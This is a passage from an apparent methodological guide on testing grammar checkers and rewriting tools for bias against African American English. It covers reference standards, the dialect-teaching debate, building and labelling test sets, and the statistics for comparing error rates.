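A sentence can have several good corrections, so some test sets include references from more than one annotator. The usual scoring program for F0.5 compares the system's output with each annotator's version and uses the one that gives the best result. If researchers added a reference by an AAVE speaker, a tool would no longer be penalised for keeping "be working", but it wouldn't be penalised for removing it either, because it could still match the standard English reference. To find out how often a tool removes dialect, researchers have to score it against the AAVE references separately.

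References also miss most valid corrections. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, had crowd workers correct 52 short sentences from learners' essays, and estimated that each had an average of 1,351 valid corrections. Many were rare, but other workers judged even the rarest valid 78% of the time. A perfect system, which corrected sentences the way people do, would score an F0.5 of only 0.42 against two references. Two real systems scored higher by making a few safe changes.

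Choshen and Abend argue that this scoring trains systems to leave a phrase alone when it has many possible corrections, since any one of them probably won't match the reference. Systems might therefore leave some AAVE unchanged, but they are unlikely to do so with the absent copula, because "She happy" has one obvious standard English correction. Adding "is" will probably match the annotator's correction, so the scoring rewards this kind of change.

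Writing teachers made a similar complaint about the SAT, an American college admissions test, after its publishers added a section on correct usage in 1974. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 1974) asked them to remove the section, arguing that a test with "a single dialect standard as the norm" was racially and socially biased. The direct stakes are different for a grammar benchmark, because it ranks software rather than students. But makers of grammar tools use benchmarks to choose between systems, so a dialect preference in the reference corrections can end up in the product.

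### Four kinds of suggestion

A single count of right and wrong suggestions mixes together things that evaluators need to know separately. A better test would sort suggestions into four kinds:

| Kind | Original | Suggestion | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | I work wiht kids | I work with kids | Right under all three standards |
| Change of dialect only | She tall | She is tall | Depends on the standard |
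| Change of meaning through misreading | He be working | He is working | Wrong under all three standards |
| Style or tone remark | There are some who argue | Some argue | Report separately |

Changes of meaning should be counted separately because nobody wants them. Even a writer who asked for standard English has received a bad correction if "He be working" becomes "He is working". *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) includes a guide for annotators that gives "They been left" as an example of remote past "been". The sentence means that they left a long time ago. A tool that changed it to "They have been left" would produce correct standard English, but the sentence would now mean that someone had abandoned them.

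Someone who knows AAVE has to check for these cases, and a background in teaching English may not be enough. *Black Linguistic Justice from Theory to Practice* (Franz, Grue and colleagues, 2024) describes Franz's earlier study of graded papers from community college writing courses. The instructors said they wanted students to use language flexibly, but often corrected or penalised AAVE patterns, or labelled them inaccurately. Annotators with similar training could easily make the same mistakes when they write references.

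Evaluators may also find it hard to tell a correct fix from a change of dialect. The guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* lists "He eat", without the final "-s", as an AAVE form, but a hurried writer of standard English could type the same thing. The rest of the message may help, especially if it contains other AAVE features. Otherwise, evaluators can ask the writer, or put the case in an "unclear" group and report the group's size so that the results don't look more certain than they are.

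Existing scoring software won't do this sorting. ERRANT, a program many researchers use, compares an original sentence with its correction and assigns each edit to one of 25 main types, such as spelling or verb tense. These types are based mostly on parts of speech and word forms, so a change from "be working" to "works" would go in a verb category alongside learners' mistakes. ERRANT could still save evaluators some work by splitting a rewritten sentence into separate edits, so that a corrected typo doesn't hide a wrongly changed verb.

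Style and tone remarks are a less clearly defined group. Curzan and colleagues distinguish features of a social group's speech from choices such as "different from" or "different than", where both versions are arguably standard English. Recommending one of these over the other is a matter of preference, so it doesn't suit a right-or-wrong count. Of the eight programs Hamilton and McMahon compared, two gave feedback on tone, three gave feedback on formality, and four scored "fluency" without explaining what they measured.

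Tone advice can still be about dialect. A tool might flag no grammar errors in "I be working with kids" but mark the sentence as too informal. If evaluators counted only grammar corrections, a maker could improve its results by relabelling them as tone advice. Evaluators should therefore note whether each suggestion applies to a dialect feature and whether accepting it would remove that feature.

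### The dispute over teaching standard English

Whether a suggestion that changes a writer's dialect counts as wrong depends on what the tool owes its users. American writing teachers have argued about a similar question for fifty years. The main association for college writing teachers, the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), voted 79 to 20 in April 1974 to adopt a resolution affirming "the students' right to their own patterns and varieties of language". CCCC's *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974) argued that a dialect's prestige comes from the power of the people who speak it, so calling another group's dialect unacceptable is an attempt at social dominance. It added that teachers who do this may be rejecting the students themselves.

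The statement said that students preparing for jobs that involve formal writing should know that employers would expect what it called "edited American English", and that students who wanted to write it should learn its forms as additional options. It objected to punishing students for using anything else. CCCC reaffirmed the statement in 2003 and 2014.

One of the statement's arguments goes too far. It said that differences between dialects never affect the underlying meaning, and gave "he is" and "he be" as forms that different dialects might require in the same slot. If the second dialect is AAVE, treating these forms as equivalent misreads a habit as a current activity. The case for respecting AAVE is stronger without the claim, because AAVE can mark a habit with one short verb, and a tool that changes "be" to "is" removes that meaning.

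#### The case for standard English

Critics of the 1974 statement thought it would hurt the students it was meant to help. In *How to Teach Standard English*, Zorn argues that systematic grammar teaching helps students avoid mistakes "as defined by every reader in a position to influence their public lives" and gives them more control over their sentences when they revise. In his longer reply to CCCC, *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (2010), named after the statement, he maintains that formal standard English remains the academic norm and that students have no right to neglect it.

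The literary critic Stanley Fish made a related argument in the *New York Times* in 2009. He conceded that standard English may protect the existing social order, but said this was a reason to teach it, since students who lacked it would be exposed to prejudice. By the same argument, a checker that doesn't flag "be working" in a job application fails to warn the applicant about the reader's prejudice.

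The educator Lisa Delpit accepts much of this but does not accept that standard English is better. In *Lisa Delpit on Power and Pedagogy*, a set of extracts from a 1988 article, she says that people with power have their own codes, including ways of talking and writing, and that outsiders learn these more easily when someone states the rules. Middle-class children learn the codes at home. If a teacher avoids stating the rules, perhaps out of respect for the students' own voices, other children may be judged by rules that nobody has told them. Delpit describes a Black doctoral student who was furious that his writing teacher had the class edit one another's papers, because he had come to learn formal language and structure.

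Delpit adds that students should learn the codes and also learn that they are arbitrary and reflect who has power. A grammar checker could teach a little of both. It could show the writer the rule with "Standard English uses 'is' here" rather than "Incorrect verb form," which is false when the writer is using AAVE.

#### The case for the writer's own variety

In *Should Writer's Use They Own English?*, Young replies to Fish that other people's attitudes, not the dialect itself, make its speakers vulnerable to prejudice, and that teaching everyone to avoid the dialect leaves those attitudes in place. Young also denies that formal writing has to be in standard English. He recommends "code-meshing", which means blending dialects within one piece of writing, and points out that politicians and journalists already do it. One of his examples is a pair of tweets to President Obama from Senator Chuck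 Grassley, an Iowa Republican, which mixed standard grammar with texting abbreviations and a Black rhetorical technique.

Young wrote his essay largely in AAVE and published it in an academic journal. A tool that inferred his aim from the genre would have "corrected" nearly every sentence, including those that made his case. Evaluators who infer a writer's aim from the type of document will have the same problem, although writers like Young are probably rare enough that the guess would usually be right.

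By 2020, when Young chaired CCCC, its position had hardened. CCCC's *This Ain't Another Statement! This is a DEMAND for Black Linguistic Justice!* (2020), written by six Black language scholars, demanded that teachers stop treating standard English as the accepted norm and stop teaching Black students to code-switch, which here means keeping AAVE for some settings and using standard English in others. Baker-Bell (2020), who chaired the group, argues that a teacher who values AAVE only as a bridge to standard English still ranks white people's English above it. Perryman-Clark (2021), in *Does the Universe Tilt to the Side of Linguistic Justice?*, reports that the association's executive committee approved the statement; members had voted on the 1974 statement.

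In response to the claim that students need standard English to succeed, the 2020 statement asks whether it will stop people from judging Black students by the colour of their skin. It won't, but it could still remove one of several reasons a prejudiced reader has for rejecting an application. Knowing whether it does would require evidence about how readers react to AAVE.

Some Black scholars reject this approach. In *Book Review—A Critique of Anti-Racism in Rhetoric and Composition*, Barnes describes a book by Erec Smith, a Black professor of rhetoric who has experienced discrimination in universities. Smith argues that teachers can disempower students while believing they are empowering them. Students may also disagree with their teachers. In *GenAI*, Thompson and Pokhrel support giving students' own language more room, and Pokhrel teaches a unit on the subject at a historically Black university.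 Many of her students write essays criticising the dominance of standard English, but some seem to want to write them in standard English.

#### What carries over to writing tools

A grammar checker is a poor teacher if all it does is correct. In an essay reprinted by the AFT, a teachers' union, Delpit says that people learn a new dialect best by talking with its speakers, not through constant correction. She admits that her mother and teachers corrected every other word she said, and that she did learn standard English. Franz and colleagues cite research showing that correcting AAVE features doesn't motivate students to learn and can distract them from more important parts of their writing. They suggest that instructors point out a pattern and ask what the student wants to do with it. A tool could ask a similar question once per document and apply the answer to every habitual "be".

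A tool can respect a writer's dialect without writing in it. Thompson and Pokhrel asked ChatGPT for a recipe in Black English and got "Granny's Soulful Mac and Cheese", full of spellings such as "dat" and "yo'", which they compare to a minstrel show. A tool that suggested AAVE forms to AAVE speakers could easily insult them. It would be enough to leave alone the forms they had already used.

The writer's stated aim has the best claim to be the reference standard when evaluators can learn it, because the writer lives with the consequences of the text. Supporters of the 2020 statement could object that an AAVE speaker may ask for standard English only because employers demand it, and that recording the request as a free choice hides this pressure. That is a good reason to report how many changes the request leads to, but a weak reason for a tool to refuse the request, because the writer would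 suffer the consequences of a protest that someone else chose.

Often nobody will have recorded an aim, and evaluators should then report dialect changes separately instead of counting them as successes or errors. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calls treating AAVE as something to correct a form of linguistic discrimination, while Zorn would regard many of the same corrections as a service. People on either side could use the separate figure, and neither side has reason to defend a tool that misses typos or turns "He be working" into "He is working". The 1974 statement similarly recommended testing how well students write in their own dialects and, if it is also necessary to know whether they have mastered edited American English, testing that separately.

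## Choosing and labelling the test text

If evaluators choose test text poorly, they may find a gap that has little to do with dialect, or miss a real one. For example, almost any spelling checker will flag "talmbout" ("talking about") in a tweet, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle AAVE grammar in an email.

### Finding or making AAVE text

Evaluators can collect AAVE that people wrote for their own reasons, ask AAVE speakers to rewrite standard English, or have software convert it.

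#### Natural text from Twitter

TwitterAAE is a large collection of natural text released with the dialect model used in most of the toxicity studies. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built it for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, starting with public tweets from 2013 that carried a location. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. They averaged these shares over each person's tweets to get what they call a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and neighbourhood.

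They then fitted a model that treats every tweet as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each group. The census figures provide a starting guess at the mixture, and the words in the tweet can shift it. A tweet in standard English from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low score for the African American vocabulary. Finally, they collected all the tweets from users whose overall score for one vocabulary was at least 80%, which gave them 830,000 tweets for the African American vocabulary and 7.3 million for the white-aligned one.

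A score of 0.8 means the model attributes about 80% of a tweet's words to the vocabulary it associates with Black neighbourhoods. It is not the probability that the tweet is AAVE or that its author is Black, and an AAVE speaker might not recognise the tweet as AAVE. The vocabulary labels can also be inaccurate. For example, the model's "Asian" vocabulary includes many words from Spanish and other foreign languages.

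The scores partly reflect grammar. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the African American-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, and completive "done" about 9 times. But both were most common in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 and less common above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter. An evaluator who used only those tweets would get fewer examples of the grammar that a checker should be tested on.

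Routine data cleaning can also remove AAVE. A popular language identification program classified 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 tweets that this program or Twitter's own software had rejected as not English, and found only three that were clearly in another language.

#### Conversion by rules

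Software can turn any standard English text into a matching dialect version with almost no manual work. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for 189 grammatical features across 50 varieties of English. The program labels the parts of speech in a sentence and how the words relate, then finds where a rule applies. The rule for negative concord, for example, requires a negated verb with an indefinite object. The program can turn "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera", but it should not add a second negative to "He doesn't have the camera".

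How often the program applies each rule depends on eWAVE, a database in which linguists rated how common each feature is in each variety. The program always applies an obligatory feature, applies one of medium frequency 60% of the time, and applies a rare one 30% of the time. Evaluators can also switch on a single rule to find out which feature triggers a flag.

Speakers have found several faults in text like this. Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier set of rules, for AAVE alone, in *VALUE*, and paid AAVE speakers in Atlanta to check the output. Some mistakes came from applying rules too widely. AAVE speakers can drop the possessive "'s", as in "Rolanda bed", but it should stay in the brand name Reese's Pieces. The speakers also objected to "dey" for "there are", a spelling the researchers had taken from the linguistics literature. The researchers warn that the dialect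 may look exaggerated because the program inserts features wherever it can.

Small error rates add up when a sentence contains many changes. If each change is right 95% of the time, a sentence with five changes has a 77% chance of being entirely right. In the Multi-VALUE study, speakers of Chicano English accepted 82.7% of the converted questions, while speakers of Indian English, whose version contained more changes, accepted 66.1%. Only one of the 72 annotators spoke Urban African American English (the study's term).

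In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) had native linguists review eWAVE's features for national varieties of English. Only 34% of the linguists' ratings of how common the features were matched eWAVE's, and speakers found text made from its rules exaggerated and often antiquated. One Irish English example contained "thou". The varieties did not include AAVE, so the 34% doesn't apply to it directly, but the findings are a reason to have AAVE speakers check any text made this way.

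#### Text written by language models

AAVE written by a language model is a poor substitute for text from real speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compares interviews with AAVE speakers to imitations written by three models. The speakers used habitual "be" about 30 times per 10,000 sentences, and the models used it between 5 and 14 times. One model used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers did, while another hardly used it. The imitations also repeatedly brought up poverty, gangs and absent fathers. A test built from them would measure how a writing tool handles a stereotype of AAVE.

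#### Rewrites by AAVE speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 maths, logic, coding and planning problems in AAVE. Researchers can use the resulting pairs, called ReDial, to check whether a model solves the same problem in both dialects. The average success rate of the models they tested in late 2024 fell from 59.7% on the standard English versions to 52.9% on the AAVE ones. They also used rules to add AAVE features to the original problems. Performance generally got worse as they added more features, but even with the maximum number, it fell noticeably less than with the human rewrites.

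One explanation is that the rules miss much of what people do with a dialect. A speaker might write "wrap it up" instead of "encode the answer", and no rule about verb forms would produce that. But some rewriters made the instructions chattier and less precise. In one coding problem, the line telling the model what to name its function became "You gon' make sure the function name right, which gotta python_function". Part of the extra drop may therefore come from unclear instructions. A writing tool that does well on rule-converted text may still do badly on AAVE that people wrote.

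### Matching the kind of writing

People use grammar checkers and rewriting tools on emails, essays and reports, which differ from tweets in length, punctuation and tone. Blodgett and colleagues left out retweets, tweets with links and tweets from anyone with 1,000 or more followers to keep the text conversational. The tweets averaged about nine words. They would better suit a test of phone autocorrect, but people sent most of them from phones, so autocorrect may already have changed some of the text.

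Another common source is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which has transcripts of more than 220 interviews with AAVE speakers. It contains plenty of natural grammar, but the transcribers chose the spelling and punctuation. Speakers may also shift from AAVE towards standard English with strangers, so De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker.

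Many people probably make the same shift when they write to a manager. A realistic work email might have one absent copula in three paragraphs of standard English, so a test should include text with few dialect features as well as text with many. A tool might accept "He be working" in a message full of AAVE, where the context helps, but change it to "He is working" in an otherwise standard email.

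Evaluators will probably have to commission workplace writing by AAVE speakers. They could ask speakers to write an email to a colleague or part of a report, with autocorrect switched off, and to say what they would want a checker to do with it. The answers would also record what each writer wanted, which existing test sets lack.

### Separating dialect from slang and typing slips

If evaluators compare casual AAVE with polished standard English, they can't tell whether the tool reacted to the dialect or to the casual style. Using casual tweets for both groups only partly solves this. Blodgett and colleagues found that 79.1% of the words most typical of the African American-aligned tweets were missing from a large dictionary, compared with 58.2% for the white-aligned ones. Some of the missing words were spellings that reflect AAVE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and others were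 abbreviations such as "dnt". A spelling checker would flag both kinds, even if its maker had removed every rule that affects AAVE grammar.

A better comparison varies the dialect and the casual style separately, as in this invented example:

| | Tidy | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| AAVE | She be helping me with my homework. | she be helping me w my hmwork |
| Standard English | She usually helps me with my homework. | she usually helps me w my hmwork |

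If a tool flags only "w" and "hmwork", it is responding to the abbreviations. If it also flags "be helping" in both AAVE versions, it is responding to the grammar too. Spellings such as "iont" need their own label, because they belong to the dialect but a tool may treat them as typos.

Two studies of language models used controls of this kind. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to their standard English problems until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the AAVE versions. The larger models still did worse on the AAVE, so messy text alone could not explain the results. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI email assistants cope with different ways of phrasing a request. The researchers used Multi-VALUE to produce four varieties of English, not including AAVE, and made a separate version with grammatical slips that belonged to no dialect.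 When the assistant had to answer questions about a person's emails, accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 percentage points for the dialects and 1.8 for the slips, which suggests that dialect may not account for the whole 3-point drop.

### What pairs control for, and what translation changes

Paired text removes differences in topic. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar approach in speech recognition, where researchers had Black and white speakers say the same words. The researchers could then be fairly sure that the higher error rate for Black speakers came from how the systems processed the sound, not from what the speakers had chosen to say.

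Written pairs are harder to make, because a translator may change more than the dialect. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) collected AAVE from tweets, Reddit posts and comments, interviews, focus groups and hip-hop lyrics, and had four native AAVE speakers write standard English counterparts. One original was "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone & dats thee ONLY shit WRK." The translator added the missing "is", but also removed the capitals, spelled out "WRK" and changed "shit" to "thing". A tool would probably make fewer suggestions for the counterpart even if it did not flag the missing "is". In the Twitter pairs, the AAVE versions averaged 0.78 words from a list of potentially toxic terms, and the counterparts averaged 0.54.

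Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling translators to change only the dialect features and leave any typos in place. A second AAVE speaker should then check the meaning. The annotators who checked the REAL-AAE corpus, for instance, judged whether each standard English version kept the original meaning and whether the AAVE sounded natural.

Deas and colleagues dropped sentences that had no good counterpart in standard English, which left 346 pairs. That makes sense for a study of translation, but a writing tool may do the most damage to these sentences. Evaluators could keep them in a separate, unpaired set and have AAVE speakers judge the tool's suggestions directly.

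### Who should label the text

People who speak AAVE should mark which parts of each sentence are dialect features and which are mistakes. They also need to know standard English well, or they could miss mistakes in the comparison text. Dacon wrote guidelines for annotators who mainly spoke AAVE and considered themselves bidialectal, meaning they used both varieties.

Annotators should come from several regions and age groups. Those who checked VALUE all came from Atlanta and might have rejected a form that is normal in Chicago. REAL-AAE asked its annotators which region's AAVE they knew best and how familiar they were with it in writing, and evaluators can do the same.

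The wording of the question matters too. The Atlanta annotators first disagreed mainly because some sentences followed AAVE grammar but would have been awkward to say in certain company. The researchers split the task into one question about grammar and another about how people in the annotator's community would receive the sentence. They also stopped asking whether sentences were "acceptable", because the word reminded annotators of people who had called their speech improper. For grammar, they instead asked whether the words and their order "make sense". For a writing tool, a useful second question would be whether someone might write the sentence in an email.

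#### Measuring agreement

If only one annotator labels the text, readers can't tell a fact about AAVE from that person's opinion. Three annotators judged each VALUE sentence. For the rule that turns "there is some milk" into "it's some milk", a majority accepted 91.4% of the changes, but all three accepted only 57.9%. Evaluators should therefore publish each annotator's vote as well as the majority verdict.

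Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha can be low even when annotators nearly always agree. Suppose two people judge 100 sentences. They both accept 90, both reject 2, and disagree on 8. They agree on 92%, but because they accept almost everything, they would agree on about 89% by chance, so alpha is only 0.29.

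The VALUE annotators had an alpha of 0.26, which understates their agreement for the same reason. Deas and colleagues reported 0.80, but they measured how similar the annotators' translations were. Two translations of one sentence usually share many words, so the figures aren't comparable. Reporting the share of unanimous verdicts alongside alpha makes the result easier to interpret.

#### Using software to find dialect features

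Some features are so rare that finding them by hand is slow. At the rate Dunlap and McCoy measured in interviews, someone would have to read about 67,000 sentences to find 200 with habitual "be". Software could search for likely examples, but its reported accuracy can mislead. Dunlap and McCoy's rule-based detector for habitual "be" was right about 99% of the time on a small hand-labelled sample. A program that never reported habitual "be" would be right 99.7% of the time at the rate they measured.

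Precision and recall are more informative. On the interview excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Flash made far fewer false positives with its reasoning mode on. When De Timmerman and colleagues also had the model write its own instructions, with a warning about false positives, its average precision rose to 0.85, with a recall of 0.98. But its precision for the absent copula was only 0.68, so about a third of the excerpts it flagged for that feature didn't have it. Some of the models' mistakes came from mixing up features, such as labelling "we was" an absent copula.

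One linguist, who was not an AAVE speaker, supplied the correct answers for that test. The models were also small ones from 2025, so current models may do better. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* reports that a text's formality can affect the results of models looking for habitual "be" and negative concord. A model like that might miss AAVE in formal emails, where evaluators most need to find it. Software is still useful for a first search if AAVE speakers check what it finds and read a random sample of what it passed over.

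### Consent, pay and guesses about race

The people whose tweets are in TwitterAAE posted them publicly but didn't volunteer for a study of dialect. Commissioned text avoids this problem, because writers can agree in advance to how evaluators will use and share it. Pay should cover both the writing and the labelling. Annotators may also need protection from offensive material. The VALUE annotators found highly offensive sentences in the standard English source text, and the researchers then filtered it and let people skip tasks or take breaks. Anyone who downloads VALUE must promise, among other things, not to use it for mockery or impersonation.

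Recruiting through a contractor makes these conditions harder to guarantee. Lin and colleagues admit that they did not fully control how their data vendor found annotators. They also let annotators keep personal details private. This protected the annotators but made it harder to study how their backgrounds affected the rewrites.

Guessing users' race from their writing and comparing error rates is a poor substitute for labelled test text. It is intrusive, and it would understate the gap between dialects because many Black people write mostly in standard English. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of AAVE sentences and 5% of standard English ones, and a third of the sentences in the "Black" group are AAVE. The tool would wrongly flag 10% of that group's sentences. If the other group wrote only standard English, the gap would appear to be 5 percentage points instead of 15.

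The guesses could also harm people. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data researchers use to test for bias, lists dialect as a sensitive feature of TwitterAAE because it is related to race. Deas and colleagues warn that systems that understand AAVE could enable more police surveillance of minority groups. A company that scored its users' private drafts for AAVE would create a record that others could use to guess the users' race. Evaluators can avoid this by labelling the dialect of sentences from volunteers and not guessing the race of ordinary users.

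### A specification for a usable test set

For a grammar checker or rewriting tool, a usable test set would contain:

- Emails, essays, reports and messages by paid AAVE speakers of different ages and from different regions, with a note of what each writer wanted from the tool.
- Texts with one or two dialect features as well as texts with many.
- A standard English counterpart for each text where one exists, with the same tone and typing slips, and a second AAVE speaker's check that the meaning is the same.
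- Informal standard English by other writers, with similar amounts of slang and similar kinds of slips.
- Labels from at least three AAVE speakers that separate dialect grammar, dialect spelling and mistakes, with the individual votes included.
- A small set of rule-converted sentences that each change one feature, for finding the cause of a flag.

The number of texts depends on how small a gap the evaluators need to detect. None of the existing resources meets the whole specification:

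| Resource | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterAAE | Hundreds of thousands of natural tweets | Very short texts; dialect estimated from words and location; no pairs |
| CORAAL | Natural speech from several regions and generations | Transcribers' spelling and punctuation; no pairs |
| VALUE and Multi-VALUE | Exact pairs and control over each feature | Exaggerated or misplaced features; little checking of Multi-VALUE by AAVE speakers |
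| ReDial | 1,216 pairs by AAVE speakers | Maths, logic, coding and planning problems; one writer and one AAVE-speaking checker per text |
| Pairs from Deas and colleagues | 346 natural texts with counterparts by AAVE speakers | Few texts; no emails or essays; counterparts that also change tone and spelling |

A maker on a small budget could start with the Reddit comments that Deas and colleagues collected, which average 24 words and are closer to ordinary prose than the tweets or lyrics. It would need to rewrite the counterparts so that they keep the comments' tone and slips. It would still need new volunteers for the emails and essays, which are the part most worth paying for.

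## Calculating and comparing error rates by dialect

Once the test text has labels, evaluators can run the tool on it and count its mistakes. For example, they might test a hypothetical grammar checker on 1,000 standard English sentences and 1,000 AAVE sentences. By the rules of the writer's own variety, 800 sentences in each set are correct and 200 contain an error, such as "wiht" for "with".

| Result | Standard English | AAVE |
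|---|---|---|
| Clean sentences the checker flags (false positives, FP) | 40 | 240 |
| Clean sentences it leaves alone (true negatives, TN) | 760 | 560 |
| Sentences with slips that it flags (true positives, TP) | 160 | 150 |
| Sentences with slips that it misses (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 50 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
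| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 40 / 800 = 5% | 240 / 800 = 30% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 160 / 200 = 80% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 160 / 200 = 80% | 150 / 390 = 38% |
| F0.5 | (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The checker finds slips almost equally well in both dialects, but it wrongly flags six times as many clean sentences in AAVE. About six in ten of the flags on the AAVE sentences are wrong, compared with two in ten for standard English.

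F0.5 also reflects the problem but doesn't identify its cause. A checker that never flagged a clean sentence and found only 13% of the slips would also score 0.43. Bryant and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which a system that makes only bad changes and a system that changes nothing both score 0.

If 5% of the clean sentences that people run through the checker are in AAVE, the overall false-positive rate barely reflects the gap:

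0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

The overall rate also gives the maker little reason to fix the problem. Halving the AAVE rate to 15% would lower the overall rate to 5.5%, but cutting the standard English rate from 5% to 4% would lower it to 5.3%.

### The same results under another reference standard

If the evaluators judge the AAVE sentences by standard English instead, 500 of the 800 clean ones now count as errors because they contain a form that standard English doesn't allow, such as an absent copula. The checker had flagged 200 of those 500 and 40 of the other 300.

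| Measure for the AAVE sentences | Judged by the writer's variety | Judged by standard English |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 240 / 800 = 30% | 40 / 300 = 13% |
| Recall | 150 / 200 = 75% | 350 / 700 = 50% |
| Precision | 150 / 390 = 38% | 350 / 390 = 90% |
| F0.5 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The checker and the text are the same, but most of the gap has disappeared. Precision is now higher for AAVE than for standard English. Only recall got worse, because the checker did not flag 300 of the dialect sentences. A developer who tried to improve recall would train the checker to flag more AAVE.

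Publishing the results under both standards would show readers how much the error rates depend on the choice of standard. A gap of 13% against 5% remains even though those 300 sentences contain nothing that standard English rules out, so the checker must be flagging something else, perhaps slang or names missing from its dictionary.

### How precise the gap is

Another 800 sentences would have given slightly different rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this kind of uncertainty in tests of language models, and they work equally well for a grammar checker. The standard error, a measure of how much a result would vary from sample to sample, is calculated for the gap between two rates p₁ and p₂ as follows:

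standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

With rates of 0.05 and 0.30 and 800 clean sentences in each group, it comes to 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap:

25 ± 1.96 × 1.8 = about 21.5 to 28.5 percentage points

If evaluators repeated the test many times with new sentences, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true gap. The calculation assumes that the sentences were sampled randomly and independently. The interval reflects only sampling uncertainty, so it would be just as narrow if the annotators had mislabelled half the sentences.

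#### How many sentences a test needs

Smaller gaps need much larger samples. Suppose evaluators want to be able to tell a 5% false-positive rate from an 8% one. They choose a test that would find a gap of that size 80% of the time (its power) and report a gap that doesn't exist 5% of the time. Miller's formula then gives the number of clean sentences for each dialect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² = about 1,055

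The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If a fifth of the sentences contain slips, the evaluators need about 1,320 sentences per dialect to get that many clean ones. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 6.5% would take about 3,770 clean sentences per dialect. The 800 in the example are enough to detect a difference between 5% and about 8.5%.

A small test that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that the tool treats both dialects alike. To support that claim, evaluators can decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore, say 2 points either way, and check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside that range. A measured gap of 1 point with an interval from −3 to 5 would not pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits before the test.

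In very large tests, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors of AI-written text on 135,389 academic documents by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. (One of the three works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.) On the documents from before ChatGPT, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% after editing. The change was highly statistically significant but made no practical difference, because the detector already misclassified nearly all of these documents.

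### Paired text and repeated writers

The interval above assumes that the two sets contain unrelated sentences. If each AAVE sentence has a standard English counterpart, the results are linked, since a rare surname could trigger a flag in both versions. Evaluators should then compare the versions pair by pair. The rates in the example could have come from these 800 pairs:

| | Standard English version flagged | Standard English version left alone |
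|---|---|---|
| AAVE version flagged | 30 | 210 |
| AAVE version left alone | 10 | 550 |

The checker treated both versions the same way in 580 pairs. The evidence of unequal treatment comes from the other 220, where it flagged only the AAVE version 210 times and only the standard English version 10 times. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split this uneven would be if dialect made no difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software package for comparing test results, uses an exact calculation when fewer than 25 pairs differ and an approximation when more do.

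Chance is not a plausible explanation for a split of 210 to 10, but it is for a split of 12 to 4, because 16 tosses of a fair coin give a result at least that lopsided about 8% of the time.

The paired standard error is:

standard error = √((share of pairs with different results − gap²) / number of pairs)

Here the standard error is √((0.275 − 0.0625) / 800), or 1.6 points, and the interval narrows slightly to between 21.8 and 28.2 points. Pairing helps more when the two versions usually get the same result. Suppose the checker flags only the AAVE version in 4% of pairs, only the standard English version in 1%, and both in another 4%. The false-positive rates are then 8% and 5%, and about 430 pairs are enough to detect the gap with 80% power, compared with 1,055 sentences in each group without pairing.

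#### Sentences by the same writer

Test sets usually contain many sentences by each person. Someone who often drops the copula will collect flag after flag, so a twentieth sentence by that writer adds less information than a first sentence by someone new. If 40 people each wrote 20 of the 800 sentences, the uncertainty in the rate grows by this factor:

variance multiplier = 1 + (sentences per writer − 1) × correlation

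The correlation is 0 if one sentence's result doesn't help predict the results for the writer's other sentences. It is 1 if all of a writer's sentences get the same result, in which case the 800 sentences would be equivalent to only 40 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 2.9, which makes the 800 sentences equivalent to about 276 independent ones. If the standard English set has the same structure, the interval for the gap then widens to 19–31 points.

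Evaluators don't have to estimate the correlation themselves. They can resample the data by writer, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Draw 40 AAVE writers at random from the original 40, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and do the same for the standard English writers.
2. Keep all the sentences by each writer drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
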